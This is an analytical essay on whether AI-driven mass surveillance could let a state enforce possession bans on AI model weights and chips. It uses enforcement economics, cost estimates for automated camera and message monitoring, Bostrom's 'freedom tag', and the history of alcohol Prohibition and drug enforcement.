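# Whether AI surveillance would let a state enforce bans on AI models and chips

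## What a possession ban requires and what it costs to enforce

Governments have long banned possession of widely held goods such as firearms and drugs, but they have usually enforced those bans only partially because watching everyone who might break them cost too much. AI systems can now review messages, payment records, camera feeds and meter data for a small fraction of the cost of human staff. Would that let a state enforce a ban on possessing AI models and the chips that run them?

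### The ban and its objects

A possession ban makes it an offence to hold a thing, as distinct from making, selling or using it. Possession is usually harder to detect than sale or use. A sale has two parties and usually a payment, and use tends to have some effect on the world, but a person can keep a thing in a drawer for years without using it. The party that would want such a ban on AI is a consolidator, meaning a state, coalition or group that tries to bring all advanced AI under its own control. Its motive might be fear of misuse or ambition, but the enforcement problem is much the same either way.

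The ban would cover model weights and AI chips. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. AI chips are processors suited to training or inference, and they range from data center accelerators to powerful consumer graphics cards.

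A ban on chips is much like a ban on guns. Somebody has to make each chip in a factory, ship it and sell it. A chip sits in one place at a time and draws power, and when the police seize it, there is one fewer in the world. Model weights are files, which a holder can easily copy onto a drive that fits in a pocket, so seizing one copy leaves the others intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. It also finds that major open-weight releases since January 2025 have narrowed the capability gap with the leading closed models, so the files in circulation include capable models.

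A consolidator might hope to control model files by controlling the chips needed to run them, but it would be hard to define which chips the law should cover. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which deals with access to AI in poorer countries, notes that smaller versions of open-weight models run on conventional servers. It also cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports that the cost of inference at the performance level of GPT-3.5, a leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A narrow legal definition of AI chips will therefore miss machines that can run a useful model, while a broad one will make many owners of gaming computers suspects.

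### The enforcement chain

Passing a possession ban is easier than enforcing it. Enforcement requires a series of steps, here called the enforcement chain: define the offence, detect it, identify the holder, confirm the violation, seize the banned item or punish the holder, and keep doing all this for as long as the ban lasts. A city that requires a licence for every firearm, for example, has to carry out each step.

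The legislature must first define the offence. A firearms ban has to specify whether a barrel without a trigger counts as a firearm, or a rusted pistol in an attic. The line is harder to draw for models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its provider supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run it. That definition is sensible for researchers, but a lawmaker who borrowed it would leave a loophole for anyone who stored the weights and the code separately. The lawmaker would also still have to decide whether the ban covers weights that a user has altered by further training.

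The next step is detection, in which the police learn that an unlicensed gun exists somewhere, perhaps because someone heard a shot at night. They must then identify the holder and confirm the violation, since the noise may have been a firework or the suspect may have a licence. Only then can officers seize the gun and a court impose a penalty. The police must also keep enforcing the ban, because the owner can buy another gun next month and new residents can bring their own. Continued enforcement is even harder for a file, because a holder with a hidden backup can restore it on the evening after the raid.

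The state can punish illegal possession only if it detects the item, traces it to its owner and convicts them, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances of success at each step. If sensors detect 90% of illegal guns, police trace a third of those to an owner, and courts convict in half of the traced cases, the owner of an illegal gun faces a 15% chance of punishment. Perfect sensors would raise that to about 17%.

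### What deters a would-be holder

The standard economic account of how much enforcement a rule needs comes from two Chicago economists, Gary Becker and George Stigler. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Let B be the benefit of the offence, p the chance of paying the penalty and F the size of the penalty. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, gets B − pF from breaking the rule and nothing from keeping it, so they break it whenever B is greater than the expected penalty, pF.

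The amount of surveillance a ban needs depends on how much the banned item is worth to the people who hold it. If a banned model is worth $500 a year to a hobbyist and the fine is $10,000, the hobbyist will delete it only if the yearly chance of being caught and fined is above 5%, the point at which the expected penalty equals the model's value. (This assumes that every detection leads to a fine. Becker's p is the probability of conviction, so it already includes every step from detection to conviction.) A small firm that earns $50,000 a year from the same model would keep it and pay the fine every year, even if detection were certain.

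Possession is a continuing offence, so a holder's chance of being caught grows over time, but the threshold for deterrence stays at 5% a year. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970, Stigler (1974) gave the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If each year of possession counts as one offence, a 5% annual chance of being caught becomes 40% over ten years. But the holder also benefits every year. A hobbyist who gains $500 a year is caught after 20 years on average, by which time the gains total $10,000, the same as the fine.

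Real people are not risk-neutral. Becker showed that a rise in the probability of conviction, p, deters offenders who like risk more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment, F, while the reverse holds for offenders who dislike risk. He cited two studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. This would favour surveillance over harsher punishment, since surveillance raises p. However, the evidence concerns crimes such as robbery, burglary and car theft in the 1960s, so it is a weak guide to how a company's lawyers or a programmer with a banned model on a spare drive would respond.

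### Why the penalty cannot do all the work

If only the product pF matters, a state can save money by cutting p to a tenth, multiplying the fine by ten and dismissing most of the police. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is a p close to zero and an enormous F. He thought something like this explained the harsh penalties of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries in English-speaking countries, where few offenders were caught.

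Relying on high penalties has several problems. Juries and judges may refuse to convict when the penalty is very high, as Becker noted, in which case a larger F lowers p. English law of that period prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. To deter the hobbyist with a p of 0.05%, the state would also need a fine of $1 million, which most households could not pay, so it would have to turn to prison. A fine only transfers money, while a prison sentence requires the public to pay for guards, buildings and food, in addition to the harm to the prisoner.

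Stigler also objected that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra penalty that gives an offender a reason to stop at the smaller offence. A law that gave ten years for a single model file would give its holder no reason not to keep fifty or pass copies to friends.

Stigler observed that an agency could catch nearly all the guilty if nobody limited how many innocent people it charged and convicted. Wrongful convictions cost money and erode trust. They also weaken the deterrent, because obeying the ban no longer guarantees that a person will avoid punishment. If people who obey the ban face a 1% chance of the $10,000 fine and people who break it face 5%, obedience saves only $400 in expected penalties, and the hobbyist with $500 to gain goes back to breaking the rule. Raising F would restore the gap, but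 it would also mean heavier punishment for every person wrongly convicted.

A state that wants compliance has to pay for detection, and the cost limits how much it buys. Stigler regarded this cost as the decisive reason why no society enforces its rules completely. "With enough policemen, almost every speeding automobile could be identified," he wrote. He also pointed out that citizens do much of the work themselves, by guarding their property and reporting what happens to them. A possession ban gets little of this help, because people aren't injured by what is on a neighbour's hard drive and have little reason to report it. The state therefore has to do most of the looking itself.

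### Three costs

Becker wrote the total loss to society as D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO. Here O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders; f is the penalty, and b converts the penalty into its cost to society (about zero for a fine, more than one for prison). C combines the costs of patrols, detectives and judges. In *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1992) separated monitoring from investigation. They argued that an agency that monitors has to set its effort before it knows how serious an offence is, while an agency that investigates can put more effort into the serious ones.

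For a possession ban it helps to cut the bill into three. None of these economists uses quite this division, and it is only a bookkeeping device:

- Watching costs the number of people monitored times the cost of monitoring each.
- Investigating costs the number of alerts times the cost of following up each.
- Sanctioning costs the number of cases times the cost of each, including courts, seizures and prisons.

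An example with invented figures shows why the division is useful. Suppose that watching one person for a year costs $100 with human staff and $1 with AI. Suppose also that one person in a hundred sets off an alert, and that each alert costs $2,000 to investigate. One alert in twenty becomes a case, which costs $20,000.

| | Watching | Investigating | Sanctioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff watch 1 million people | $100m | $20m | $10m | $130m |
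| AI watches 1 million people | $1m | $20m | $10m | $31m |
| AI watches 10 million people | $10m | $200m | $100m | $310m |

AI cuts the total cost of enforcement by three quarters when the state monitors a million people. Making the monitoring free would then save only another million dollars. If the state uses the cheaper monitoring to cover ten times as many people, enforcement costs more than it did before AI, and nearly all of the money goes to investigators and courts.

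The table holds constant several factors that could change. AI could also make investigations cheaper by checking records and discarding bad alerts before a person sees them, and a ban that deters people will produce fewer cases. The economic theory, though old, is consistent with this hopeful view. By the figures Becker used, wages and salaries made up 85 to 90% of all police costs in the 1960s, and he expected technologies such as wiretapping and computers to make enforcement cheaper. But costs could also be higher than the table shows, because a poor detector watching a law-abiding population could produce far more than one alert per hundred people.

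The disagreement over AI and possession bans is mainly about which of the three costs limited enforcement in the past and which of them AI reduces. One view is that the limit was human labour, especially for surveillance, and that AI removes it. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the prospect of "perfect enforcement", in which even minor infractions are detected and penalised. A second view is that bans such as alcohol prohibition failed for reasons that cheaper surveillance would not have fixed, including strong demand and a public and police unwilling to enforce the law. A third is that a consolidator can ignore hobbyists, because a ban enforced on companies, hosting services and large chip clusters would control most of the AI that matters.

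## The view that AI surveillance removes the limit

Some writers argue that states have left their laws partly unenforced because they had too few people to examine the evidence, and that AI ends this shortage. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, makes this argument briefly in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), written during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. He was writing about political repression rather than a ban on AI, but the argument also applies to such a ban.

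This view starts from the claim that the data already exist. Banks, phone carriers, internet providers and email services keep records of what their customers do, and cameras film streets and shops. Patel argues that the government has never had enough staff to watch all the footage, compare all the payments and read all the messages, but that AI can now do that work. Someone who buys a banned chip leaves a payment record, and someone who downloads a banned model leaves a trace with an internet provider. Either may also mention it in a message to a friend. A state that could read all of this would have plenty of evidence for finding violators.

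Patel adds that the reading would be legal because the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches in the United States, does not protect data that people share with a third party. This overstates the law, since the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). But a government set on enforcing a ban could pass new statutes or stretch old ones. Patel gives the example of the National Security Agency, which collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years. A 2001 law allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court accepted that this covered all of the phone records.

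A bigger gap is between the data somebody has collected and the data the state holds. Many shop cameras record to a box in the back room, and the state would have to connect each camera before software could analyze the footage.

### The price of watching every camera

Patel estimated the cost of having a model process footage from every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which a model processes text or images) and a price of $0.10 per million tokens.

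| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per camera per year | 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 | 3.15 million |
| Tokens per camera per year | 3.15 million × 1,000 | 3.15 billion |
| Cost per camera per year | 3,154 million tokens × $0.10 per million | $315 |
| Cost of all cameras per year | $315 × 100 million | $31.5 billion |

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. It is about $93 per US resident and less than half a percent of annual federal spending. The United States could already afford it at current prices.

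The total is proportional to each of the four inputs, and Patel gives no source for the number of cameras. Processing a frame every second would bring the cost to $315 billion. The estimate also covers only input tokens. If the model wrote a 50-token note on every frame, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, the cost would rise by a fifth. Transmitting and storing the video would add to it further. But most frames show an empty car park or corridor, and a cheap motion detector could discard them before they reached the model.

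For enforcing a possession ban, messages and payment records are more useful than street cameras, which cannot show what is on a hard drive. They are also far cheaper to analyze than video, although the video estimate gets the attention. Suppose that each of 340 million residents sends and receives 100 messages a day, at 100 tokens each. That makes 3.65 million tokens per resident a year, which a model at Patel's price would read for 37 cents. Covering the whole country would cost about $124 million a year.

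### How fast the price falls

Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year. Again he gives no source, and published measurements vary. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, and found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of five to ten per year. Patel's figure is at the top of that range. Stanford's AI Index reported a 280-fold fall in the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, which is about 19-fold a year and well above Patel's figure.

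Some of the disagreement comes from what people measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the measured fall in prices depends on the benchmark and the level of performance, and that prices also drop when companies cut their markups. A state that ran models on its own chips would pay no markup, so it would not benefit from those cuts. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They found that prices still fell by a factor of about three per year. A state would also benefit from cheaper hardware, so three is a cautious estimate of how fast its own costs would fall.

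Starting from $31.5 billion in 2026, the bill for the cameras would then develop as follows:

| Yearly fall in price | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| 5-fold | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $50 million |
| 3-fold | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $389 million |

By 2030, the projected cost varies more than a hundredfold depending on the rate chosen, but this hardly affects the argument, because a large state could pay any of these sums. The difference would matter more to smaller and poorer states.

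However, Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models, the most capable at any time, was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Which trend applies to surveillance depends on whether the task changes. Reading number plates is the same task every year, so it gets cheaper. Telling a legitimate order for computer parts from a disguised one gets harder as evaders learn what the software flags. If the state always needed the best available model to keep up with them, its costs could rise. The study's benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, so the rates may not hold for grainy video.

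### What the same work would take in people

Suppose instead that people watched the cameras, and that each guard could follow 50 screens. Watching 100 million cameras around the clock would take two million guards at any moment, or about 8.4 million in total if each worked 40 hours a week. At $50,000 a year per guard, they would cost $420 billion a year, about 13 times Patel's figure. Recruiting them might be a bigger problem than paying them, since 8.4 million people is about one in twenty American workers.

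The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, made the best-known attempt to watch a whole population with human staff. By the usual estimates, in 1989 it had around 90,000 full-time employees and somewhat under 200,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. That is roughly one employee for every 180 people, or one watcher for every 60 if informants are included. The United States would need about 1.9 million full-time employees to match the first ratio. At $50,000 each, Patel's $31.5 billion would pay for only a third of them.

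*AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier and Penney, 2026) describes East Germany's surveillance network as archaic compared with what AI makes possible. This seems right about reading, since a Stasi officer could steam open only so many letters in a day, and most of the population's mail and conversation went unmonitored. But the comparison overstates AI's advantage in two ways. First, many Stasi employees guarded buildings, checked passports at the border, interrogated suspects or ran prisons, and automated reading replaces none of them. Second, informants sat in kitchens and canteens where no official had a microphone, and they could ask a question and wait for the answer. Software that reads existing records is limited to what somebody has typed, said or done near a sensor.

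### From cheap watching to an enforced ban

The arithmetic shows that a rich state can afford to have software examine every frame, message and payment record it can obtain. To enforce a ban, the state also needs holders to do something that leaves a trace in the data, and software that can distinguish that trace from legal activity. The later steps of the enforcement chain must work too, and holders must respond by giving up the banned item instead of hiding it better.

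Patel doesn't argue for any of these steps, and he has less need to because his concern is the suppression of dissent. A government that wants to suppress dissent is looking for people who speak to others, since dissent that nobody hears does it little harm. It can also punish on suspicion, because punishing the wrong person still frightens the neighbours. But someone can use a model on a spare drive for years without anyone else knowing. AI surveillance may therefore help much less with enforcing a possession ban than with political repression.

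Other authors address the missing steps, though not with AI bans in mind. Bostrom proposes that states collect data that none of them has now, which would deal with the missing trace. Kolt describes AI agents that also carry out the later stages of enforcement. Schneier and Penney explain why people might comply even when nobody acts on the alerts.

### A monitor for every person

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) reached the idea of mass surveillance through a thought experiment. He asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology a discovery of this kind becomes available, and that civilization will then almost certainly be devastated unless it greatly strengthens its policing or its global governance.

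In Bostrom's story, the authorities try to enforce a possession ban by confiscating window panes, batteries and magnets and punishing possession harshly, perhaps by execution on the spot. They also use informants, police raids and continuous digital monitoring. But shards of glass remain scattered around, and some people hide batteries before the police can collect them. Many cities are still destroyed in this version of the story, which Bostrom calls the optimistic one.

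Punishment cannot solve the problem, because no expected penalty, in Becker's sense, would deter the few people who are determined to set off a bomb. Bostrom therefore turns to what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop them while they are still preparing the act.

Bostrom's example is a "freedom tag", a device that everybody must wear around the neck. It has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer at a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. The wearer may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. In a footnote, he suggests that a hundred randomly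 chosen citizens could review each anonymized clip, and the authorities would receive it if at least ten thought it needed a closer look.

For a ban on AI models, the tag's most important feature is that it gets around encryption. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break any ciphers, because they could see everything people type and everything on their screens. The tag would not detect a model on a drive kept in a drawer, but the model would be of little use there. Once its owner connected the drive and started asking the model questions, the tag would detect it. The ban would in effect become a ban on use, which is easier to detect than possession. A careful owner could still let the model run unattended on a hidden machine, but they would have to set up the machine and collect the results in view of their own tag.

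The $140 per person per year that commentators often cite as the price of this system is a supposition. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about that level, the world could afford to monitor everyone continuously. He doesn't break the figure down into devices, data transmission, computing and staff. Commentators also put the price at less than 1% of world output, but that depends on how output is measured. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been $1.08 trillion, which was below 1% of world output after adjusting for differences in price levels between countries, but slightly above 1% at market exchange rates.

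Patel's numbers allow a rough estimate of the computing cost. If a tag sent one image every ten seconds, interpreting the images would cost $315 a year, the same as for one of his cameras. That is more than twice Bostrom's figure of $140, but a threefold fall in price would bring it to $105, so the computing for a crude version could plausibly cost less than $140 within a year or two. Several cameras per tag, sound and a faster frame rate would raise the cost, and ten seconds is a long gap for a system meant to stop an act in progress. Making, charging, connecting and replacing eight billion tags is a separate expense, which falling AI prices would not reduce.

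Bostrom expects the system to save money overall, since near-certain detection would almost eliminate many crimes and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. This is the best reply to the previous section's table of invented figures, where cheap surveillance led to a larger bill for investigations and sanctions. If a ban deterred everybody, the state would have no cases to prosecute, but it would still have false alerts to investigate. In that table, 19 out of 20 alerts led to no case, so with ten million people under surveillance the state would still spend up to $190 million a year investigating them.

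Bostrom qualifies the proposal in ways that summaries tend to leave out. He deliberately gave the device an Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use it. He lists dangers including despots who become safe from rebellion and majorities who force their views on everyone else, and he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh them. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". The physicist Michael Nielsen shares the worry about easily made weapons but wants to keep most of what liberal institutions provide. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) suggests "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible way to guard against such weapons while preserving those benefits.

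Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority condemns, and elsewhere in the paper he refers to acts that more than 99% of the population strongly disfavour. Destroying a city meets that standard, but keeping a language model on a home computer falls far short of it, at least while millions of people use such models for work and homework. A consolidator could build the same surveillance system to enforce a much less popular ban, but it could not count on the public support that Bostrom expects after the first few cities are destroyed.

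### Perfect enforcement

To remove the limit on enforcement, AI would have to improve every step, because better detection does little if the later steps stay as they are. In the previous section's firearms example, perfect sensors raised an illegal owner's chance of punishment only from 15% to about 17%. If AI also helped the police trace 90% of detected guns and the courts convict in 90% of traced cases, the chance of punishment would be 81%.

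Kolt argues that human organizations today detect and punish only some violations because their attention and administrative capacity are limited. He considers a future in which AI agents, working at superhuman speed and scale, could detect and punish even minor ones. He calls this "perfect enforcement", a term from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 book on the internet. His nearer-term examples are agents that look for tax evasion and benefit fraud, or that watch camera feeds for traffic offences and issue citations themselves. Later, governments might let agents decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

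High detection would also let the state use milder penalties. To deter the hobbyist who stands to gain $500 a year, the fine must exceed $10,000 if the yearly chance of paying it is 5%, but about $530 is enough if the chance is 95%. Few judges would hesitate to impose a $530 fine, most households could pay it, and the state would not need to threaten prison. Deterring the firm that earns $50,000 from the same model would take a fine of about $53,000, so the penalty would have to vary with the holder's gain. Milder penalties are an attractive feature of the view, and they follow from the same theory that Becker used to recommend rare and severe punishment.

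Traffic offences are an unusually easy case, however. A speed camera's picture confirms the offence and shows the number plate, a register supplies the owner's name, and a computer sends out the fine. By contrast, a purchase record or a spike in power use only raises a suspicion that someone has a banned chip, which an official would then have to check in person. Whether perfect enforcement could extend to possession depends on how often the evidence of a violation is as complete as a speed camera's picture.

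Kolt presents this as a danger. Perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience against unjust laws nearly impossible, and people who wanted to challenge a law in court might face sanctions before a judge heard their case. It would also give great power to whoever directs the agents. A company could have them overlook offences that suited its business, and an authoritarian government could use them against its critics.

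### Compliance through fear

A state may not need to catch nearly everyone if people believe that it will. The security technologist Schneier and the legal scholar Penney expect AI surveillance to produce strong "chilling effects", in which people who think they are being watched censor themselves and conform. They say four things strengthen the effect: surveillance, personalization, uncertainty and authority. The effects of these add up, and AI combines them at a scale that used to require human analysts. Schneier and Penney quote Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, who predicted that citizens would "be on their best behavior" under constant recording.

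In the economic model, the perceived chance of being fined deters the hobbyist. Suppose the true chance is 2% a year, but stories about all-seeing AI make people believe it is 10%. With a fine of $10,000, the hobbyist expects to lose $1,000 a year by keeping the model, and so deletes it without the state having to investigate anybody. Vague rules might even help, because if nobody is sure which graphics cards count as AI chips, cautious people will sell cards that are legal.

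It is hard to say how far a consolidator could rely on this. Schneier and Penney give the example of Lao Duan, a man on a Chinese blacklist for unpaid loans. Cameras at a Beijing intersection recognized his face, and a large electronic billboard showed his name and ID number to passers-by. The example shows why people would fear such a system, but it is a single case, and the essay doesn't measure how many people change their behaviour, or for how long. A frightened owner can also hide the drive instead of wiping it, and an outside observer couldn't tell which had happened. If owners keep their models for years and nobody they know pays a fine, their estimate will fall back towards the true 2%.

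Schneier and Penney are more worried about what fear would do to social change. They point out that same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were at first both illegal and widely thought immoral. Opinion shifted first, and the law followed. This could happen only because some people could break the law and let others see that no harm came of it. Total surveillance would prevent such change from starting.

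That would benefit a consolidator by protecting the ban against one of the ways bans end. The protection would be weaker for AI than for the paper's examples, though, because a ban on models would come after years of legal use by a large part of the population, who would already have decided whether the models had harmed them.

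## The view that past bans failed for other reasons

In January 1920 the United States outlawed the trade in alcohol, which much of its population had drunk all their lives. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) is the main official account of what followed. It attributes the ban's failures partly to a shortage of people to look for offenders, but also to bribery, overloaded courts, distrustful juries and states that left enforcement to the federal government.

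People who doubt that AI surveillance could enforce a possession ban can cite records like this one. They think governments often knew that people were breaking a ban, and where, but still could not stop them.

### Alcohol prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment outlawed making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting alcoholic drinks, but not buying or drinking them. The National Prohibition Act also let people keep lawfully acquired liquor at home for their families and guests. Prohibition was therefore weaker than a possession ban, and it targeted sale and transport, which are easier to detect than possession. It is a better guide to a ban on chips than to a ban on model files. Bans on file-sharing are a closer precedent for the latter.

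The federal government had very few people to enforce Prohibition. It employed 1,512 enforcement staff in 1920, about one for every 70,000 residents, and 2,836 in 1930, about one for every 43,000. When General Lincoln Andrews took charge of enforcement in 1925, he found 280 men patrolling the entire land border with Canada and Mexico. TIME reported in 1930 that successive officials in charge of Prohibition had asked for more men, more money and more help from the states. This fits Patel's argument that states lacked the manpower to enforce their laws.

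But enforcement also disappointed in places that took it seriously. Virginia had its own enforcement force, and state officials said it was as efficient as they could make it at a practical cost. Arrests for drunkenness in Richmond still rose by more than a third in five years, and witnesses told the commission that the amount of liquor in circulation had grown steadily. Arrests can also rise because the police are stricter, so the testimony is better evidence. Kansas had banned alcohol for over fifty years, with strong public support. A federal survey in 1930 rated enforcement there as fairly normal in most counties, but bad or at most fair in the counties with the main cities.

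Much of the lawbreaking was also easy to see. Business and professional people, and even public officials, drank in hotels and cafes while the management ignored it. Good whisky was on sale nearly everywhere at prices well-off people could afford. Proof was still hard to obtain, and a hidden camera might have supplied it, but the commission also blamed pressure from customers and public opinion.

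### Bribes and empty sentences

The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* cites low pay and poor training as reasons many prohibition agents took bribes to ignore violations. In 1920 most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and by 1930 a new agent earned $2,300. A bootlegger making $50,000 a year could have doubled that new agent's salary with less than 5% of his income.

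By June 1930 the prohibition service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one in eleven, on grounds including bribery, extortion, theft and perjury. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement warned that these were only the proven cases, and that nobody could say what share of the total they made up. Staff turnover was also very high, averaging about 40% of enforcement posts a year and reaching 96% in 1921. When Congress brought the staff under civil service rules in 1927, 59% of those who took the qualifying exam failed it.

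The agents' cases then went to courts that Congress had not equipped to handle them. Liquor prosecutions in the federal courts rose sevenfold in five years. Prosecutors cleared the backlog by offering light penalties in return for guilty pleas, so organized sellers could treat the occasional fine as a business expense. The commission found that guilty pleas made up more than eight-ninths of convictions in the year to June 1930. Across all federal courts, 41.4% of convictions led to some form of imprisonment, but in three congested urban districts the figures were 6.3%, 5.0% and 3.9%.

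The state courts of St. Louis were more lenient still. Of 670 people prosecuted for liquor offences in 1926, 476 pleaded guilty and juries or judges convicted another 10. The city carried out only 30 of the sentences. The courts suspended 93% of the fines, and only four people went to jail, none for more than 60 days.

Suppose, for illustration, that St. Louis prosecuted 5% of its illegal sellers each year:

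| Change | Share of sellers prosecuted | Share of prosecutions with a sentence carried out | Yearly chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Ten times the prosecutions | 50% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Every sentence carried out | 5% | 72.5% | 3.6% |

Carrying out the sentences would have had more effect than a tenfold rise in prosecutions and required no extra surveillance. The tenfold rise would also have given the courts 6,700 cases.

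Juries also hindered enforcement. In the early years, agents made many arrests without enough evidence and searched homes and businesses unlawfully, and juries came to pay little attention to their testimony. Juries acquitted well-known night club operators in several well-publicized cases, which damaged support for the law. Even so, the number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from about 5,300 in 1921 to 14,115 in 1930, and liquor offenders made up over a third of those in the five leading federal prisons.

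### States that would not pay

The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states equal power to enforce Prohibition, on the theory that one would step in where the other failed. But many states waited for the federal government to act. According to the Congressional Research Service, fewer than half the states funded any enforcement of their own. New York repealed its prohibition law in 1923, and Montana, Wisconsin and Massachusetts had done the same by the end of 1930.

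Federal officials admitted that they could not enforce Prohibition effectively without the states. By 1930 they had in effect divided the work, handling commercial manufacture and interstate smuggling themselves and leaving the rest to the states, which might not act. A consolidator with a single national police force would avoid this problem at home but might face it again with foreign governments.

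Much of the states' reluctance came from public opinion. The commission explained that Prohibition had passed with the support of two groups. One opposed all drinking. The other wanted to close the saloons, which had a reputation for drunkenness and political corruption, but did not object to a glass of wine at home. Once the saloons had closed, the second group lost interest in the law or turned against it. A ban on AI could depend on a similar coalition. People who fear an AI-designed weapon may vote with people who dislike AI in schools, but the two groups may not agree that the police should search a student's laptop.

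### How much people drank

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales, so economists have had to estimate consumption indirectly. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to move with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how these had varied with consumption in years with official figures, then used that relationship to estimate how much people drank during Prohibition.

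"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" estimates that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then climbed to 60–70% over the next several years. The estimates rely on indirect measures, including cirrhosis deaths, arrests and deaths from alcohol, and each has weaknesses. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, arrests depend on how strictly police enforce the law, and bad liquor could kill people who drank little.

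Even by the later figure, people drank about a third less than before Prohibition, a larger drop than its reputation suggests. But Miron and Zwiebel also found that consumption was almost the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and returned to its old level only over the following decade. If enforcement had still been holding consumption down in 1932, repeal should have brought a quick rise. Changed habits or Depression poverty may explain more of the late reduction than policing does.

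Later work leaves the size of the effect uncertain. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. One explanation Miron offered is that prices may not have risen much, because black-market suppliers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimated that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%.

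The early fall and partial recovery match the commission's account. At first, violators were cautious because they did not know how far federal enforcement would go. After 1921 they learned that breaking the law was easier than they had thought. The chilling effect that Schneier and Penney expect from AI surveillance could fade in the same way.

### Drugs: enforcement as a tax

Drug laws have been enforced much more harshly than Prohibition was, so they test what happens when the state does punish. The standard account comes from Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman's 1986 article, *Risks and Prices*. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates its argument and compares it with 25 years of data.

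According to this argument, drug dealers are in business to make money, and they raise their prices to make up for the risk of seizures and prison, much as deep-sea divers receive extra pay for dangerous work. Suppose a street dealer sells 1,000 grams a year, faces a one-in-four chance of a year in prison, and would want $60,000 to serve that year. The dealer needs an extra $15,000, which adds $15 to the price of each gram. A wholesaler who faces the same risk but handles 100 kilograms needs to add only 15 cents per gram.

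Enforcement therefore works like a tax on sellers. It raises the price of the product but does not eliminate it, because someone else will replace an arrested seller if the pay covers the risk. When governments have suppressed production in one source country, farmers and traffickers elsewhere have made up the loss.

The tax can also enrich the sellers as a group. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by half a percent, doubling the price cuts purchases by about 29% but raises total spending by about 41%. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2004), in *The Economic Theory of Illegal Goods*, studied this case of inelastic demand, where buyers respond weakly to price. They found that enforcing a ban is worthwhile in this case only if consumption harms society on net, after counting its value to the users. They also showed that a tax on a legal good could reduce consumption more than the best affordable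 enforcement of a ban, even if some producers went underground to avoid the tax.

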